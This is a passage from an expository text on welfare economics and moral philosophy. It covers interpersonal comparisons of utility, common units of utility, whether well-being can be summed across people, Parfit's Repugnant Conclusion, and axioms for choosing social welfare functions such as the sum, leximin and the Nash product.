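Those other reasons might be physical. Greaves and Lederman note that a hedonist can base comparisons on similarities between brain states. If two people have similar nervous systems and suffer similar burns, the obvious hypothesis is that they feel similar pain. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, which defends interpersonal comparison, describes the position economists took from Robbins as the belief that every mind is "totally inscrutable to others."

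The similarity of human bodies is some evidence against the belief that one caste feels ten times as much satisfaction as another. Robbins is right that a blood test measures blood, but it could still tell us about satisfaction if we had reason to think the two go together, just as the expansion of a liquid in a thermometer tells us about temperature. A man who claims the greater satisfaction for his own caste would need a difference between nervous systems that could explain it. If physiologists found none, his claim would still be logically possible, but he would have no reason to believe it.

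This kind of evidence works best for large differences between similar people. It makes it very likely that a child's malaria is worse than a comfortable adult's loss of $5. It can't be used to determine whether Bob's k is 1.04 or 1.06, and the choice between X and Z depends on that difference. It is also weaker when people's brains differ in ways that affect feeling, as with chronic pain or depression. And it helps only on accounts of well-being that treat felt experience as central. Two people with the same brain activity may differ greatly in how much of what they want they are getting, since that depends on the world outside their heads.

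### A unit that everyone's preferences share

Arrow once told an interviewer, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote this remark in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* and try to construct something to add from preferences alone. They ask when a planner can consistently treat several people's utilities as amounts of the same thing, but they don't claim to measure how anyone feels. (Peter Hammond has an older paper with the same title.)

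Their starting point is an easy case. Suppose each person's utility is the number of pounds they hold plus some personal valuation of bread. They may disagree completely about bread, but an extra t pounds raises everyone's utility by exactly t, so the pound is a common unit. Caradonna and Raines then replace the pound with any family of changes φₜ, where t is the size of the change. A change of size 0 does nothing, and a change of size t followed by one of size s amounts to a single change of size t + s. Such a family is a unit for a utility function u if

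u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every feasible t. Several people's utilities are comparable if one family is a unit for all of them. The change need not involve a physical good. It could enlarge everything in a basket of goods by the same percentage, or move probability from worse prizes to better ones.

Some sets of utilities have no common unit. Suppose three people have to share and finish a cake, and each cares only about their own slice. Any change that gives one person more gives another less, so no change can raise all three utilities by the same amount. If they can leave some of the cake, an extra gram for each person can serve as the unit.

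A common unit can also fail to exist when people have the same preferences. Suppose Cara has Ann's preferences, but we have doubled her utility numbers, so whatever raises Ann's utility by 1 raises Cara's by 2. Caradonna and Raines prove that two utility functions for the same preferences share a unit only if they differ by an added constant, so Ann and Cara must be on the same scale to have a common unit. Robbins's visitor therefore could not claim extra weight over a neighbour with the same preferences. But the theory rules out his claim because it includes no information about feelings, and a hedonist with evidence that Cara feels everything more intensely would want to use that evidence.

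In general, a common unit exists if at every outcome some small change raises everyone's utility at the same rate. Mathematically, take each person's gradient, which lists how fast their utility rises in each direction. Then no weighted combination of the gradients may equal zero if the weights sum to 1, where negative weights are allowed. (The theorem also assumes that the number of independent gradients is the same everywhere.)

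### Three sums from three kinds of unit

Ann and Bob pass this test because their preferences over lotteries on the four outcomes point in different directions. They would still pass it if we multiplied Bob's numbers by any positive k. The theory therefore allows every exchange rate for these two people, and each rate corresponds to a different unit.

One possible common unit is a shift of probability from the status quo to a fixed mixture of other outcomes, counted as an equal gain for everyone. If the mixture is 51% X and 49% Z, Ann and Bob already gain equally on their 0 to 1 scales, so their numbers need no rescaling and X has the highest sum. If it is 69% X and 31% Z, Ann gains twice as much as Bob, so Bob's numbers must be doubled relative to Ann's, and Z then has the highest sum. Each shift that both people welcome gives its own weighted sum. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum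 from assumptions about risk but does not determine the weights, which Caradonna and Raines attribute to the many directions in which probability could move.

When the prizes are amounts of money, everyone agrees which is best and which is worst, so one can move probability from the worst prize to the best. This gives everyone's utility the same range, and adding these utilities gives the range-normalised sum. Ann and Bob have no outcome that both rank first, so no direction for moving probability is the obvious choice for them.

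The Nash product comes from a proportional unit. Suppose a lottery leaves Ann and Bob at the status quo with 80% probability, and we raise the remaining 20% to 40% while keeping the proportions of the other outcomes the same. Both people's expected gains double. If every doubling counts as an equal step, whether from 10% to 20% or from 20% to 40%, utility must be the logarithm of the gain over the status quo. Adding these logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the gains, so Y comes first among the four. No choice of k could put Y first, because k only multiplies Bob's scale by a constant, while the logarithm makes both scales nonlinear.

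Y wins only if we must choose one of the four outcomes outright. Tossing a coin between X and Z gives Ann an expected 0.5 and Bob 0.525, which is better for both than Y. If lotteries are allowed, the product is highest with about a 53% chance of X and a 47% chance of Z.

Caradonna and Raines prove that these units and their combinations are the only ones possible for a large enough group with sufficiently varied preferences. With lotteries over four outcomes, the group needs at least four people. If v is a person's expected utility, the comparable version is v/b when a = 0 and (1/a) ln(av + b) otherwise, apart from an added constant. The number a is the same for everyone, while b can vary between people within limits. Setting b to 0 gives the Nash product. When the units are combined, the choice of b can change which option has the highest total. With a = 1 and the same b for Ann and Bob,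 Y has the highest total if b is below 1.75, and X does if b is above 1.75.

This result answers part of an old objection to Harsanyi, that he had no reason to add expected utilities rather than some nonlinear transformation of them that represents the same preferences. In a varied population, most such transformations have no common unit, so a planner can't square everyone's expected utilities and claim to be adding amounts of one thing. Caradonna and Raines also show that a planner who meets versions of Arrow's conditions and uses only comparisons in the common unit must add the utilities. But they accept that where several units are possible, choosing one takes "additional economic or normative considerations".

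Their example about taxes shows how much can depend on that choice. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of them on the first of two goods. Tax A raises the price of the first good, tax B raises the price of the second, and both bring in the same revenue. A standard "money metric" measures how much money each household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. At the example's reference prices, the losses total 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B looks better. Caradonna and Raines show that these money metrics have no common unit. If the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the losses total 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so A looks better.

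They call the money-metric sum incoherent, and by their definition it is. But A ranks higher under the proportional unit for a reason an egalitarian would recognise. Although the two taxes cost the households the same total at current prices, A takes more from the household with an income of 2, and under the proportional unit each pound that household loses counts half as much as a pound lost by the others. Agreeing on such a unit means deciding whether a pound matters half as much to someone twice as rich, which is the kind of question Robbins said economics couldn't answer.

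## Whether different people's well-being can be added

Even if we could measure everyone's well-being in the same unit, and so knew who is better off than whom and by how much, it wouldn't follow that well-being can be added. The three levels in the profile (9, 6, 4) would be meaningful, and so would the gaps between them, but their sum, 19, might not measure anything. Any numbers can be added, whatever they stand for, so the fact that these have a sum doesn't show that people's well-being has one.

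Many philosophers assume that different people's well-being can be added. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) imagined an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, because they contain nothing good except "muzak and potatoes". Each life contains little happiness, but together they contain more than the lives of a smaller, very happy population. He compared this to milk, the greatest mass of which might be in a vast heap of bottles with only one drop in each. Parfit (2016) used the image again. He hoped to avoid the conclusion that the drab population is better, but he took for granted that its total happiness is greater.

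Nobody can pool different people's happiness and weigh it, as one can with milk, and Bentham himself doubted that it could be added. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, quotes a manuscript in which Bentham calls it vain to talk of adding quantities that remain as distinct afterwards as they were before. One man's happiness will never be another's, so "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Bentham kept adding happiness anyway. He called its additivity a "fictitious postulatum", an assumption that is strictly a fiction but that political reasoning needs. According to *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013), he thought that giving up the calculation of pleasures and pains meant giving up reason, although he also noted in a manuscript that money divides into countable parts and pleasure does not.

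Binmore takes Bentham's remark about apples and pears to be about units. Two people's utility scales are like thermometers in two rooms, and we can't tell which room is warmer until we know that both use the same degrees. But Bentham's reason was that one person's happiness is never another's, which would be true even if the units matched. That reason doesn't seem enough to rule out addition, because twenty apples and twenty pears remain distinct and still make forty pieces of fruit with a combined weight.

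### What temperature lacks

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel looks for the feature that allows weights and lengths to be added, and asks whether well-being has it. One of his comparisons is with temperature. If two buckets of water are both at 2 °C, their temperatures don't in any sense add up to 4 °C. Adding the same temperatures in Fahrenheit gives 35.6° + 35.6° = 71.2°, which is about 21.8 °C. The figure of 4 is the sum of how far each bucket is above freezing, but that is a sum of temperature differences, and the freezing point of water is only a convenient starting point.

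We can add gains and losses in well-being measured on an interval scale. If Ann and Bob gain equally and Cat gains twice as much as either, Cat's gain equals the sum of theirs. If the three people's levels of well-being change from (9, 6, 4) to (7, 6, 5), the net change is −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, and we can calculate this without assuming that the totals, 19 and 18, mean anything.

A group can have an average level of well-being without having a total, as long as we can compare its members' levels. The average is the level from which everyone's differences cancel out. If four people are at levels 9, 6, 4 and 5, their average is 6, because the differences from it are +3, 0, −2 and −1, and these still cancel out if we move the zero of the scale. Sidgwick described the utilitarian goal as the number of people living times their average happiness, in a passage that an ethics handout from Pomona College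 (2021) quotes. But an interval scale doesn't fix the zero, and moving it changes this product, so multiplying the average by the number of people doesn't give a meaningful total.

The philosopher John Broome claimed in 1991 that an interval scale with a common unit is enough to add up people's well-being, because no permitted change of scale alters how the sums rank outcomes with the same people in them. Nebel replies that ranking people by the logarithm of their height also gives the same order in inches as in metres, but nobody concludes that each person has a logarithm of height as well as a height. That ranking just represents the order of people's heights. Likewise, when the population is fixed, the ranking by sums represents the net gains and losses between outcomes.

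Adding levels requires a zero that isn't arbitrary, and philosophers have proposed several. Zero might be the level of a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse, the level that lives approach as they get shorter, or the value of never existing. Nebel objects that each proposal depends on disputed assumptions and that the proposals may pick out different levels. Calling a level zero doesn't show that people at that level have zero well-being, any more than the Celsius scale shows that freezing water has zero temperature.

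Even a true zero might not be enough to let us add different people's well-being. We also need to know what adding it would mean. Density has a true zero, but piling up feathers doesn't add their densities together, so no heap of them is as dense as an anvil.

### How rods add up

Measurement theorists call a quantity extensive if there is a way of combining things that corresponds to adding their numbers. Length is the standard example, because laying rods end to end adds their lengths. We write a ≽ b for "a is at least as long as b", a ≻ b for "a is longer than b" and a ∼ b for "a and b are equally long". The rod we get by joining a and b is a ○ b, and na is n exact copies of a joined together. Length is extensive because it satisfies five axioms.

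| Axiom | In symbols | What it means for rods |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c | If a is no shorter than b, and b is no shorter than c, then a is no shorter than c |
| Completeness | a ≽ b or b ≽ a | Any two rods are comparable in length |
| Weak Associativity | a ○ (b ○ c) ∼ (a ○ b) ○ c | It makes no difference which join we make first |
| Independence | a ≽ b if and only if a ○ c ≽ b ○ c, and if and only if c ○ a ≽ c ○ b | Joining the same rod to both, at either end, never changes which is longer |
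| Archimedean axiom | If a ≻ b, then for any c and d there is some n for which na ○ c ≽ nb ○ d | No rod is infinitely longer than another |

The Archimedean axiom is the hardest to read, but an example with rods illustrates it. One side starts with c, a 1 cm rod, and the other with d, a 100 cm rod. Each time we add a copy of a, which is 11 cm long, to the first side and a copy of b, which is 10 cm long, to the second, the gap shrinks by 1 cm. After 99 copies, both sides are 1,090 cm long. If d were infinitely longer than c, the first side would never catch up.

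The five axioms hold if and only if we can give every rod a number u so that longer rods get higher numbers and

u(a ○ b) = u(a) + u(b).

In this equation, the plus sign means that the sum of two lengths is the length of the rod we get by joining the two rods. We can still choose the unit, by multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant, but we can't choose the zero, because something has the value zero only if joining it to anything else makes no difference. The axioms also allow negative values, which well-being would need, since some things make a life worse.

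Nebel asks whether there is a natural way of combining the things that are good or bad for people that satisfies these axioms. It has to be natural because otherwise we could stipulate that "combining" two buckets at 2 °C means pointing to a third bucket at 4 °C, and then temperature would be extensive too. Nebel also says that he has no independent understanding of what it would mean to add degrees of well-being directly, without combining anything that has them. By contrast, we understand how to add masses because we know what happens when we put objects together.

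Nebel accepts Transitivity and Completeness for well-being, although some philosophers reject them. Those who reject Completeness think two lives can differ so much that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Nebel believes they are mistaken, but adds that if they are right, lists of numbers might represent well-being where single numbers can't. He has more serious doubts about Independence and the Archimedean axiom.

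### Joining stretches of life

We could combine stretches of life by having one person live through them one after another. Nebel develops this idea from the method Kahneman and colleagues used to add up one person's moments of pleasure and pain. A segment is any finite stretch of a possible life. We write a ≽ b when living through segment a is at least as good for a person as living through segment b. The combination a ○ b is a segment that begins with something as good as a and continues with something as good as b. It uses equally good substitutes because nobody could live through the last moments of Joan of Arc's life and then part of the musician Jerry Garcia's childhood.

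The sum of your well-being and mine would then be the value of one long life, made up of a segment as good as your whole life followed by one as good as mine. For simplicity, Nebel assumes that a segment is equally good for anyone who lives through it.

Independence implies that the order of the segments makes no difference. Many people think a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even if both consist of equally good parts. They may also think that the parts of a life affect each other's value. Suppose a woman spends her youth working to become an astronaut and then succeeds. Her life as a whole might be worse if we replaced her youth with one that was just as good in itself but had nothing to do with space. Independence also rules out giving extra weight to the best moment of a life, to its ending, to variety, or to learning from past mistakes.

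Someone who thinks only feelings matter can reply, as Kahneman and colleagues did about the tennis, that the record of feelings already includes such effects. If the astronaut enjoys her first flight more because she worked for it, the extra joy counts in the later segment. But this reply won't satisfy someone who thinks her success makes the years of training more worthwhile than they felt at the time.

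The Archimedean axiom creates a different problem. Parfit imagined choosing between two futures. In the Century of Ecstasy, he would live for another hundred years at an extremely high quality of life. In the Drab Eternity, he would live forever on muzak and potatoes, in a life always barely worth living. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its parts, the drab life is better if it lasts long enough. If a year of ecstasy is worth 100 and a drab year is worth 0.01, the century is worth 10,000, and the drab life is worth more than that after a million years. This is a single-life version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent ones.

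Parfit preferred the Century of Ecstasy and thought it would be better for him. Each drab day would have some value, he argued, but no amount of that value could be as good as the century. This doesn't fit well with the comparison with bottles of milk, since enough single drops will always fill a bottle. Parfit anticipated this shift in a footnote near the start of the essay, where he says that his talk of quantity assumes that a life goes better if it contains more of whatever makes life worth living, and that he will drop this assumption later.

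We could try to save a kind of addition by giving each segment two numbers and looking at the second only when the first is tied, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. Any amount of ecstasy would then outrank any amount of drabness. But if we keep Independence, we must also accept the awkward conclusion that a single second of ecstasy is better than a drab life of any length. Suppose we cut the century into n equally good pieces, and k drab segments were at least as good as one piece. Independence would let us replace the pieces one at a time, each with k drab segments, without ever making the life worse. After n replacements, nk drab segments would be at least as good as the whole century, which Parfit denies. If he is right, no number of drab segments is as good as even one piece, however short.

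Nebel finds this implausible. Parfit faced a related difficulty when he tried to apply his view to whole populations. Haydn's music is very good, though not as good as Mozart's, other music is not much worse than Haydn's, and so on down to muzak. Parfit conceded that this gradual decline makes it hard to claim that the best things are worth more than any amount of what is nearly as good. In 2016 he was still trying to defend "a strong form of lexical superiority", the technical name for this kind of priority.

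A hedonist who measures a life by the area under a curve of pleasure already accepts both disputed axioms, and can add up two people's lives as easily as two afternoons. Nebel wants another account, both because the objections trouble him and because he doesn't see why adding well-being across people should depend on the controversial claim that one person's well-being adds up over time.

### Putting lives side by side

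We can leave each life whole and combine lives by putting them in the same population. Joining the populations (9, 6) and (4, 5) gives (9, 6, 4, 5). If someone is in both populations, we replace one of their two lives with an equally good life lived by someone else. This seems similar to the example of the bottles of milk, but we still have to say what the combined population has more of. Nebel considers three possibilities.

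One way to read a ≽ b is that population a is at least as good as population b. Read this way, the relation satisfies the axioms only if the best population is always the one with the greatest total. A total utilitarian can accept that, but an egalitarian will reject Independence. Suppose an egalitarian scores a population by adding up its levels and subtracting a penalty for inequality, equal to the sum of the gaps between each pair of people divided by the number of people. Then (5, 5) scores 10 and (4, 7) scores 11 − 1.5 = 9.5, so the equal pair is better. Now add a person at level 7 to both. The population (5, 5, 7) scores 17 − 4/3, or about 15.7, while (4, 7, 7) scores 18 − 2 = 16, so adding the same person has reversed the ranking. This egalitarian still cares about total well-being, since her score starts from a sum, but she can't explain what that sum is by saying that better populations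 have more of it.

A second possibility is to let a ≽ b mean that a contains at least as much well-being as b. This doesn't assume that bigger totals are better, but it comes close to assuming what we wanted to explain. Nebel compares well-being with beauty. Michelangelo's David is beautiful, and a figurine made of pasta may have some beauty too, but the two don't seem to contain a combined amount of it. Someone who doesn't already believe that populations contain amounts of well-being has no reason to think it is more like milk than like beauty in this respect.

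The remaining possibility is to compare populations by how good the lives are for the people who live them. Three people at level 9 are each better off than any of a thousand people at level 2, so it is natural to say that the smaller population is better for its members than the larger one is for its own. Adding more people at level 2 doesn't change this. But an additive measure would rank the larger population higher, with a total of 2,000 against 27, so this comparison isn't additive.

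According to Nebel, the underlying problem is that a life is good for the person who lives it, while the goodness of a population doesn't seem to be goodness for anyone in particular.

### Living every life in turn

We can treat the combined goodness as good for someone by imagining one person who lives many lives one after another, without remembering the earlier ones or expecting the later ones. This person might live Britney Spears's life and then Napoleon's. Let a ≽ b mean that it is at least as good for a person to live sequence a as to live sequence b. The total well-being in a world is then the value of a sequence made up of every life in it. The philosopher C. I. Lewis similarly proposed in 1946 that we compare two outcomes by imagining that "you had to live the lives of each of them seriatim". Others have used this thought experiment as a rule for choosing between outcomes, but Nebel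 uses it only to define the sum.

Unlike joining segments, this method allows the parts of a life to affect each other's value. A life that goes from misery to joy can be better than its reverse, because we add only whole lives. But Independence now applies to the lives in the sequence. Suppose your life, a, and a very different life, b, are equally good. Then living a twice must be exactly as good for you as living b and then a, though someone who likes variety might disagree. If your life is good, the axioms also imply that living it again would be better still, however many times you had already lived it. Many people who would call their lives good would not want that.

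The order of the lives might matter too. Nebel imagines someone who spends one life working for justice and then comes back as a despicable person who ruins that work. This seems worse than first causing a great injustice and then living a life devoted to repairing it, even if the lives are equally good taken one by one. The Drab Eternity also remains a problem, because if a drab life is slightly good, the Archimedean axiom requires that living enough of them in turn be better than living one wonderful life.

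Perhaps no one could live such a sequence, either. Some philosophers think a person survives only if someone later is psychologically continuous with them, for instance through memory. Others think each of us is essentially a human organism, which may have only one life. On either view, the sequences might be impossible. Nebel doesn't commit himself to either view, but he thinks it would be unfortunate if the meaning of "total well-being" depended on a theory of personal identity.

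How good a life is may also depend on things outside it. A person's life might go worse if her descendants defame her, or better if others carry on a project she contributed to. When we take a life out of its world and put it into a sequence, we assume its value stays the same. The methods based on segments and populations rely on the same assumption.

### Combining the facts that make a life good

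Nebel's last proposal combines facts about people instead of parts of their lives. It is good for you that you are happy now. It is also good for you that you are happy now and there are at least seven giraffes, but only because this includes your being happy. Suppose that, on every theory of well-being, some facts are good or bad for a person in the most basic way, without irrelevant additions like the giraffes. Nebel proposes joining these basic facts with "and" and letting the value of the conjunction be the sum of their values.

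Two facts can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values, which is the obvious difficulty with adding them. A happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood, for example, may be worse than that sum. G. E. Moore called such wholes organic unities. Nebel's solution, which builds on earlier work by Sven Danielsson, is to list the extra feature as a separate basic fact. If the childhood is worth 5, the adulthood is worth −3, and the fact that the life gets worse over time is worth −1, the total is 1. Two facts are evaluatively independent if combining them adds no further basic fact, such as the life's getting worse, and counts no basic fact twice.

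We can add well-being across people by substituting one possible person for all of them. Suppose p is good for Ann and q is good for Bob. We look for a possible person, Cat, and two independent facts about her, one as good for Cat as p is for Ann and the other as good for Cat as q is for Bob. The sum of Ann's good and Bob's good is how good it would be for Cat if both facts held. To get the total for a whole population, we take all the basic facts that make each person's life good or bad and match each one with an equally good or bad fact about a single possible person, keeping these facts independent of each other. The total is how good it would be for that person if all of them held.

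Independence is much more plausible here. If p is at least as good for Ann as q, it is hard to see how adding r could reverse the order unless r interacted with p or q, and the construction excludes such interactions. It also allows people to have different goods and the order of events in a life to matter, and the combined goodness is still goodness for someone. The Archimedean axiom remains a problem. Nebel gives no argument for it in this setting, and anyone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy will deny that enough small independent goods must outweigh a very great one.

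Nebel himself worries that the necessary substitutes may not exist. Adding up the well-being of everyone alive today would require one possible person for whom the goods and ills of more than eight billion people could all hold at once without interacting. If the most important goods consist in how the parts of a life fit together, there may be no independent substitutes for them. It also matters how specific the basic facts are. If each one described a whole possible world, no two could be true together, so there would be nothing to combine. If they were very general, a single life might involve infinitely many of them. Nebel thinks that if a sum of well-being requires all these assumptions, we should be "completely unsure" whether it exists.

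### When it matters whether the sum exists

Nebel concludes that philosophers can't take a sum of well-being for granted, because each way of making sense of it that he considers requires controversial beliefs about what is good. Someone who holds those beliefs can still add up different people's well-being. Nebel says it would be premature to conclude that there is no sum, and that he doesn't know whether there is one or whether ethics needs one.

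An economist might reply that none of this matters, because sums can rank outcomes correctly even if there is no such thing as total well-being. Several theorems show that if a ranking of outcomes meets certain conditions, we can represent it by adding up numbers, one for each person, and the sum doesn't have to be an amount of anything. In Binmore's view, one of these theorems makes Bentham's fictitious postulate an "almost trivial consequence" of assumptions about how an impartial observer chooses.

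Nebel accepts part of this reply. If we already had the right number for every person and knew how to rank outcomes from those numbers, it would make no practical difference what their sum stood for. The worry is even easier to answer when the population is fixed, because a government that wants to maximise total happiness among existing people can aim for the largest surplus of gains over losses. That surplus is meaningful on an interval scale, so the government doesn't need to know how much happiness there is altogether.

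The question matters when we are still trying to work out which ranking of outcomes is correct. Many theorists accept a principle of invariance, which says that the ranking must not depend on arbitrary features of the scale. The principle is useful because it rules out some social welfare functions, but which ones depends on the kind of scale well-being has. On an interval scale, given some modest further assumptions, the principle leads to unacceptable results about adding people to a population, such as that adding a horrible life is good if everyone else's is slightly more horrible. On a ratio scale, it still rules out some functions but avoids this result. Nebel therefore thinks we must either find a ratio scale for well-being or give up the principle. Extensive measurement is the standard way to find one, so if it fails for well-being, we should have less confidence in the principle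 and take more social welfare functions seriously.

We could escape this choice by declaring some level of well-being morally special and measuring everything from there, without claiming that it is really zero, but only if we could show that this level matters and that no other does. If somebody else could declare a second level special in the same way, the principle of invariance would no longer rule anything out, because the only rescaling of the form au + b that keeps two different levels fixed has a = 1 and b = 0, which changes nothing. Nebel is not optimistic that anyone can show that only one level matters.

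## Choosing among the functions

Suppose we had everyone's well-being on a shared scale with a true zero. We would still have to choose a function. Imagine four policies that would give the same three people these levels of well-being (the letters no longer refer to the outcomes in earlier tables):

- A: (20, 3, 1)
- B: (5, 5, 5)
- C: (9, 6, 4)
- D: (8, 8, 1)

Each policy comes first under at least one simple function.

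| Function | Formula | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + … + uₙ | 24 | 15 | 19 | 17 | A |
| Weighted sum | w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ | 26 | 25 | 27 | 19 | C |
| Minimum | the lowest u | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Product | u₁ × … × uₙ | 60 | 125 | 216 | 64 | C |
| Median | the middle u | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | D |
| Rank-weighted sum | r₁ × lowest u + … + rₙ × highest u | 34 | 45 | 47 | 37 | C |
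| γ family, with γ = 0.5 | the sum of u^(1−γ)/(1−γ) | 14.41 | 13.42 | 14.90 | 13.31 | C |

A weighted sum assigns weights to particular people, and here the third person counts three times as much as each of the others. In a rank-weighted sum, the weights depend on position, so whoever is worst off gets the largest. The table uses 5 for the lowest level, 3 for the middle and 1 for the highest. With three people, these weights give the same ranking as the egalitarian score in the previous section, which subtracted a penalty for the gaps between people.

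In the γ family, γ (gamma) is the degree of inequality aversion. A small gain to someone at level u counts in proportion to 1/u^γ, so a gain at level 3 counts 2^γ times as much as an equal gain at level 6. If γ is 0, the two gains count equally and the function is the sum. If γ is 1, the gain at level 3 counts twice as much. In this case we add up natural logarithms, because the usual formula would divide by zero, and the result ranks outcomes exactly as the product does. If γ is 5, the gain at level 3 counts 32 times as much. As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches the one given by the minimum.

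In this example, the family ranks A highest until γ reaches about 0.4, then C until γ is just below 5, and B from there on. It never ranks D highest.

The product and the γ family work properly only when every level of well-being is above zero. For example, the product gives (−2, −3, 3) the same score as (2, 3, 3), although two people with good lives in the second case have bad lives in the first.

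Engineers already build functions like these into automated systems. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a power grid that can't accept all the electricity its users generate, so the operator has to limit how much each user feeds in. Minimising the total loss corresponds to the sum, and minimising the largest individual loss corresponds to the minimum. A third method maximises the sum of the logarithms of the amounts accepted, which corresponds to the product. It never shuts anyone out completely, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

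### What each axiom excludes

The Pareto principle and anonymity already exclude some functions. Three more requirements narrow the list further:

- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, makes the outcome better.
- Separability: if some people are equally well off in two outcomes, their level makes no difference to how the outcomes rank.
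- Continuity: a tiny change in someone's level never turns a clearly better outcome into a clearly worse one.

| Function | Pareto | Anonymity | Pigou–Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No, indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum, unequal weights | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | No | Yes | No, sometimes indifferent | No | Yes |
| Minimum with tie-breaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
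| Median | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rank-weighted sum, larger weights lower down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product, or γ above 0 (positive levels) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The minimum violates the Pareto principle because it ranks (9, 6, 4) and (20, 6, 4) equally. Both the minimum and the median satisfy a weaker version, which applies only when everyone is better off. Measures of inequality violate even this version. Hall and colleagues give the example of two people who bear costs of 1 and 2 under one decision and 3 and 3 under another. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, ranks the second decision as better, although both people bear higher costs under it.

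We can repair the minimum by comparing the second-lowest levels when the lowest are tied, then the third-lowest, and so on. This rule, which philosophers call leximin, violates continuity. It ranks (4, 20, 20) above (4, 6, 9), but reverses the ranking if (4, 20, 20) becomes (3.999, 20, 20). Hall and colleagues want continuity because measurements contain errors. Under a continuous function, a small error can still change the choice, but only between options that are almost equally good. A defender of leximin could reply that measurement error is a reason to measure carefully, and doesn't show that the rule is wrong about what matters.

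The transfer principle excludes the median and, together with Pareto, any other function that ranks D above C. Moving two points from the second person to the third in D, (8, 8, 1), gives (8, 6, 3), which is better by the transfer principle. C, (9, 6, 4), is better still by Pareto. These two axioms don't settle the choice between A, B and C. The transfer principle also excludes the sum, which such transfers leave unchanged. Utilitarians therefore accept only a weaker version, on which the transfer never makes things worse. They think one point of well-being matters equally whoever gets it, so using the stronger version to argue against them assumes what they dispute.

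Egalitarians are more likely to dispute separability. The egalitarian in the previous section ranked (5, 5) above (4, 7) but reversed the order once a third person at level 7 was added. The rank-weighted sum makes the same reversal when an unaffected third person is at level 7 instead of level 1, because this changes the other two people's ranks. Someone who cares how people stand relative to each other will think the reversal is right. But if we care about the badly off only because their own lives are going badly, it is hard to see why an unaffected person's level should matter.

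If we accept all five axioms and there are at least three people, a theorem by Gérard Debreu implies that we must rank outcomes by a sum f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ), where f is continuous, always increasing and gets less steep as u rises. With the weaker transfer principle, f can also be a straight line, so ranking by the plain sum of well-being is allowed too. If all levels are positive and the ranking must also stay the same when we change the unit of a ratio scale, only the γ family remains. The axioms don't determine γ, so they leave open the choice between A, C and B.

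### Arrow's theorem and Sen's reply

All of these functions need more information than Arrow's rules, which use only people's rankings of the options. Arrow proved that, with at least two people and three options, no such rule can give a complete and consistent social ranking for every combination of individual rankings and also meet these conditions:

1. If everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
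2. The social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y, and on no other option.
3. There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences always become society's.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that the problem lies partly in how little these rules know. It isn't enough to know how strongly each person prefers one option to another on their own scale, because the impossibility persists if we can't compare different people's scales. Once we can make some comparisons between people, other rules become possible. Hall and colleagues summarise which functions are then available, given a weak Pareto condition, the independence condition and continuity. In terms of well-being, their results are:

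| What we can compare between people | What remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing, though each person has an interval scale | A dictator's numbers alone |
| Levels only | With anonymity, the level at one fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |
| Differences only | A weighted sum, or with anonymity the plain sum |
| Levels and differences | The average plus a term that depends on people's distances from it |

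If we can compare only people's levels of well-being, the minimum is the only function in its row that satisfies the weaker transfer principle. If we can't compare well-being between people at all, we can avoid a dictator by relaxing independence so that the ranking may also depend on one fixed benchmark outcome. This gives the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the benchmark.

If we can compare both levels and differences of well-being, we can mix the average and the minimum. In our example, a mixture ranks A highest if the minimum has less than about 36% of the weight, C if it has between 36% and 57%, and B if it has more. The extra information gives us more functions to choose from, which makes the choice harder.

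Hall and colleagues advise designers to decide what they can compare and then use a function from the corresponding row. This is sensible if they have no more information. But if the sum is the only function left because we can't tell who is worse off, that doesn't show that being worse off is irrelevant. A doctor who can't measure patients' pain may have to treat them in order of arrival, but that doesn't make arrival time more important than pain.

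A similar set of axioms explains why the functions depend only on well-being. Blackorby and colleagues consider rules that may also use other facts, such as whether someone works hard or whether the press is free. They require a rule to cover every combination of facts, to rank outcomes as equally good if they are equally good for everyone, and to rank two outcomes using only information about those two. Suppose outcomes x and y differ from z and w in their non-welfare facts, but everyone is as well off in x as in z, and as well off in y as in w. Then x is as good as z, and y is as good as w, so x and y must rank in the same order as z and w. Blackorby and colleagues use steps like this to prove that the other facts can affect the ranking only through well-being. Someone who thinks hard workers deserve more will reject the second requirement, because it makes desert irrelevant whenever each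 person is equally well off in both outcomes.

### Two routes to the sum

In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers derived the sum from Pareto, anonymity, independence and the assumption that we can compare differences in well-being but not levels. On this assumption, adding a constant to one person's numbers in every outcome changes nothing real, so it must not change the ranking. We can use this to prove that A is better than C:

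1. Compare A, (20, 3, 1), with (9, 14, 1). Subtract 9 from the first person's numbers, 3 from the second's and 1 from the third's. The profiles become (11, 0, 0) and (0, 11, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. So the original two are equally good as well.
2. Compare (9, 14, 1) with (9, 6, 9). Subtracting 9, 6 and 1 gives (0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 8), so these are also equally good.
3. By Pareto, (9, 6, 9) is better than C, (9, 6, 4). So A is better than C.

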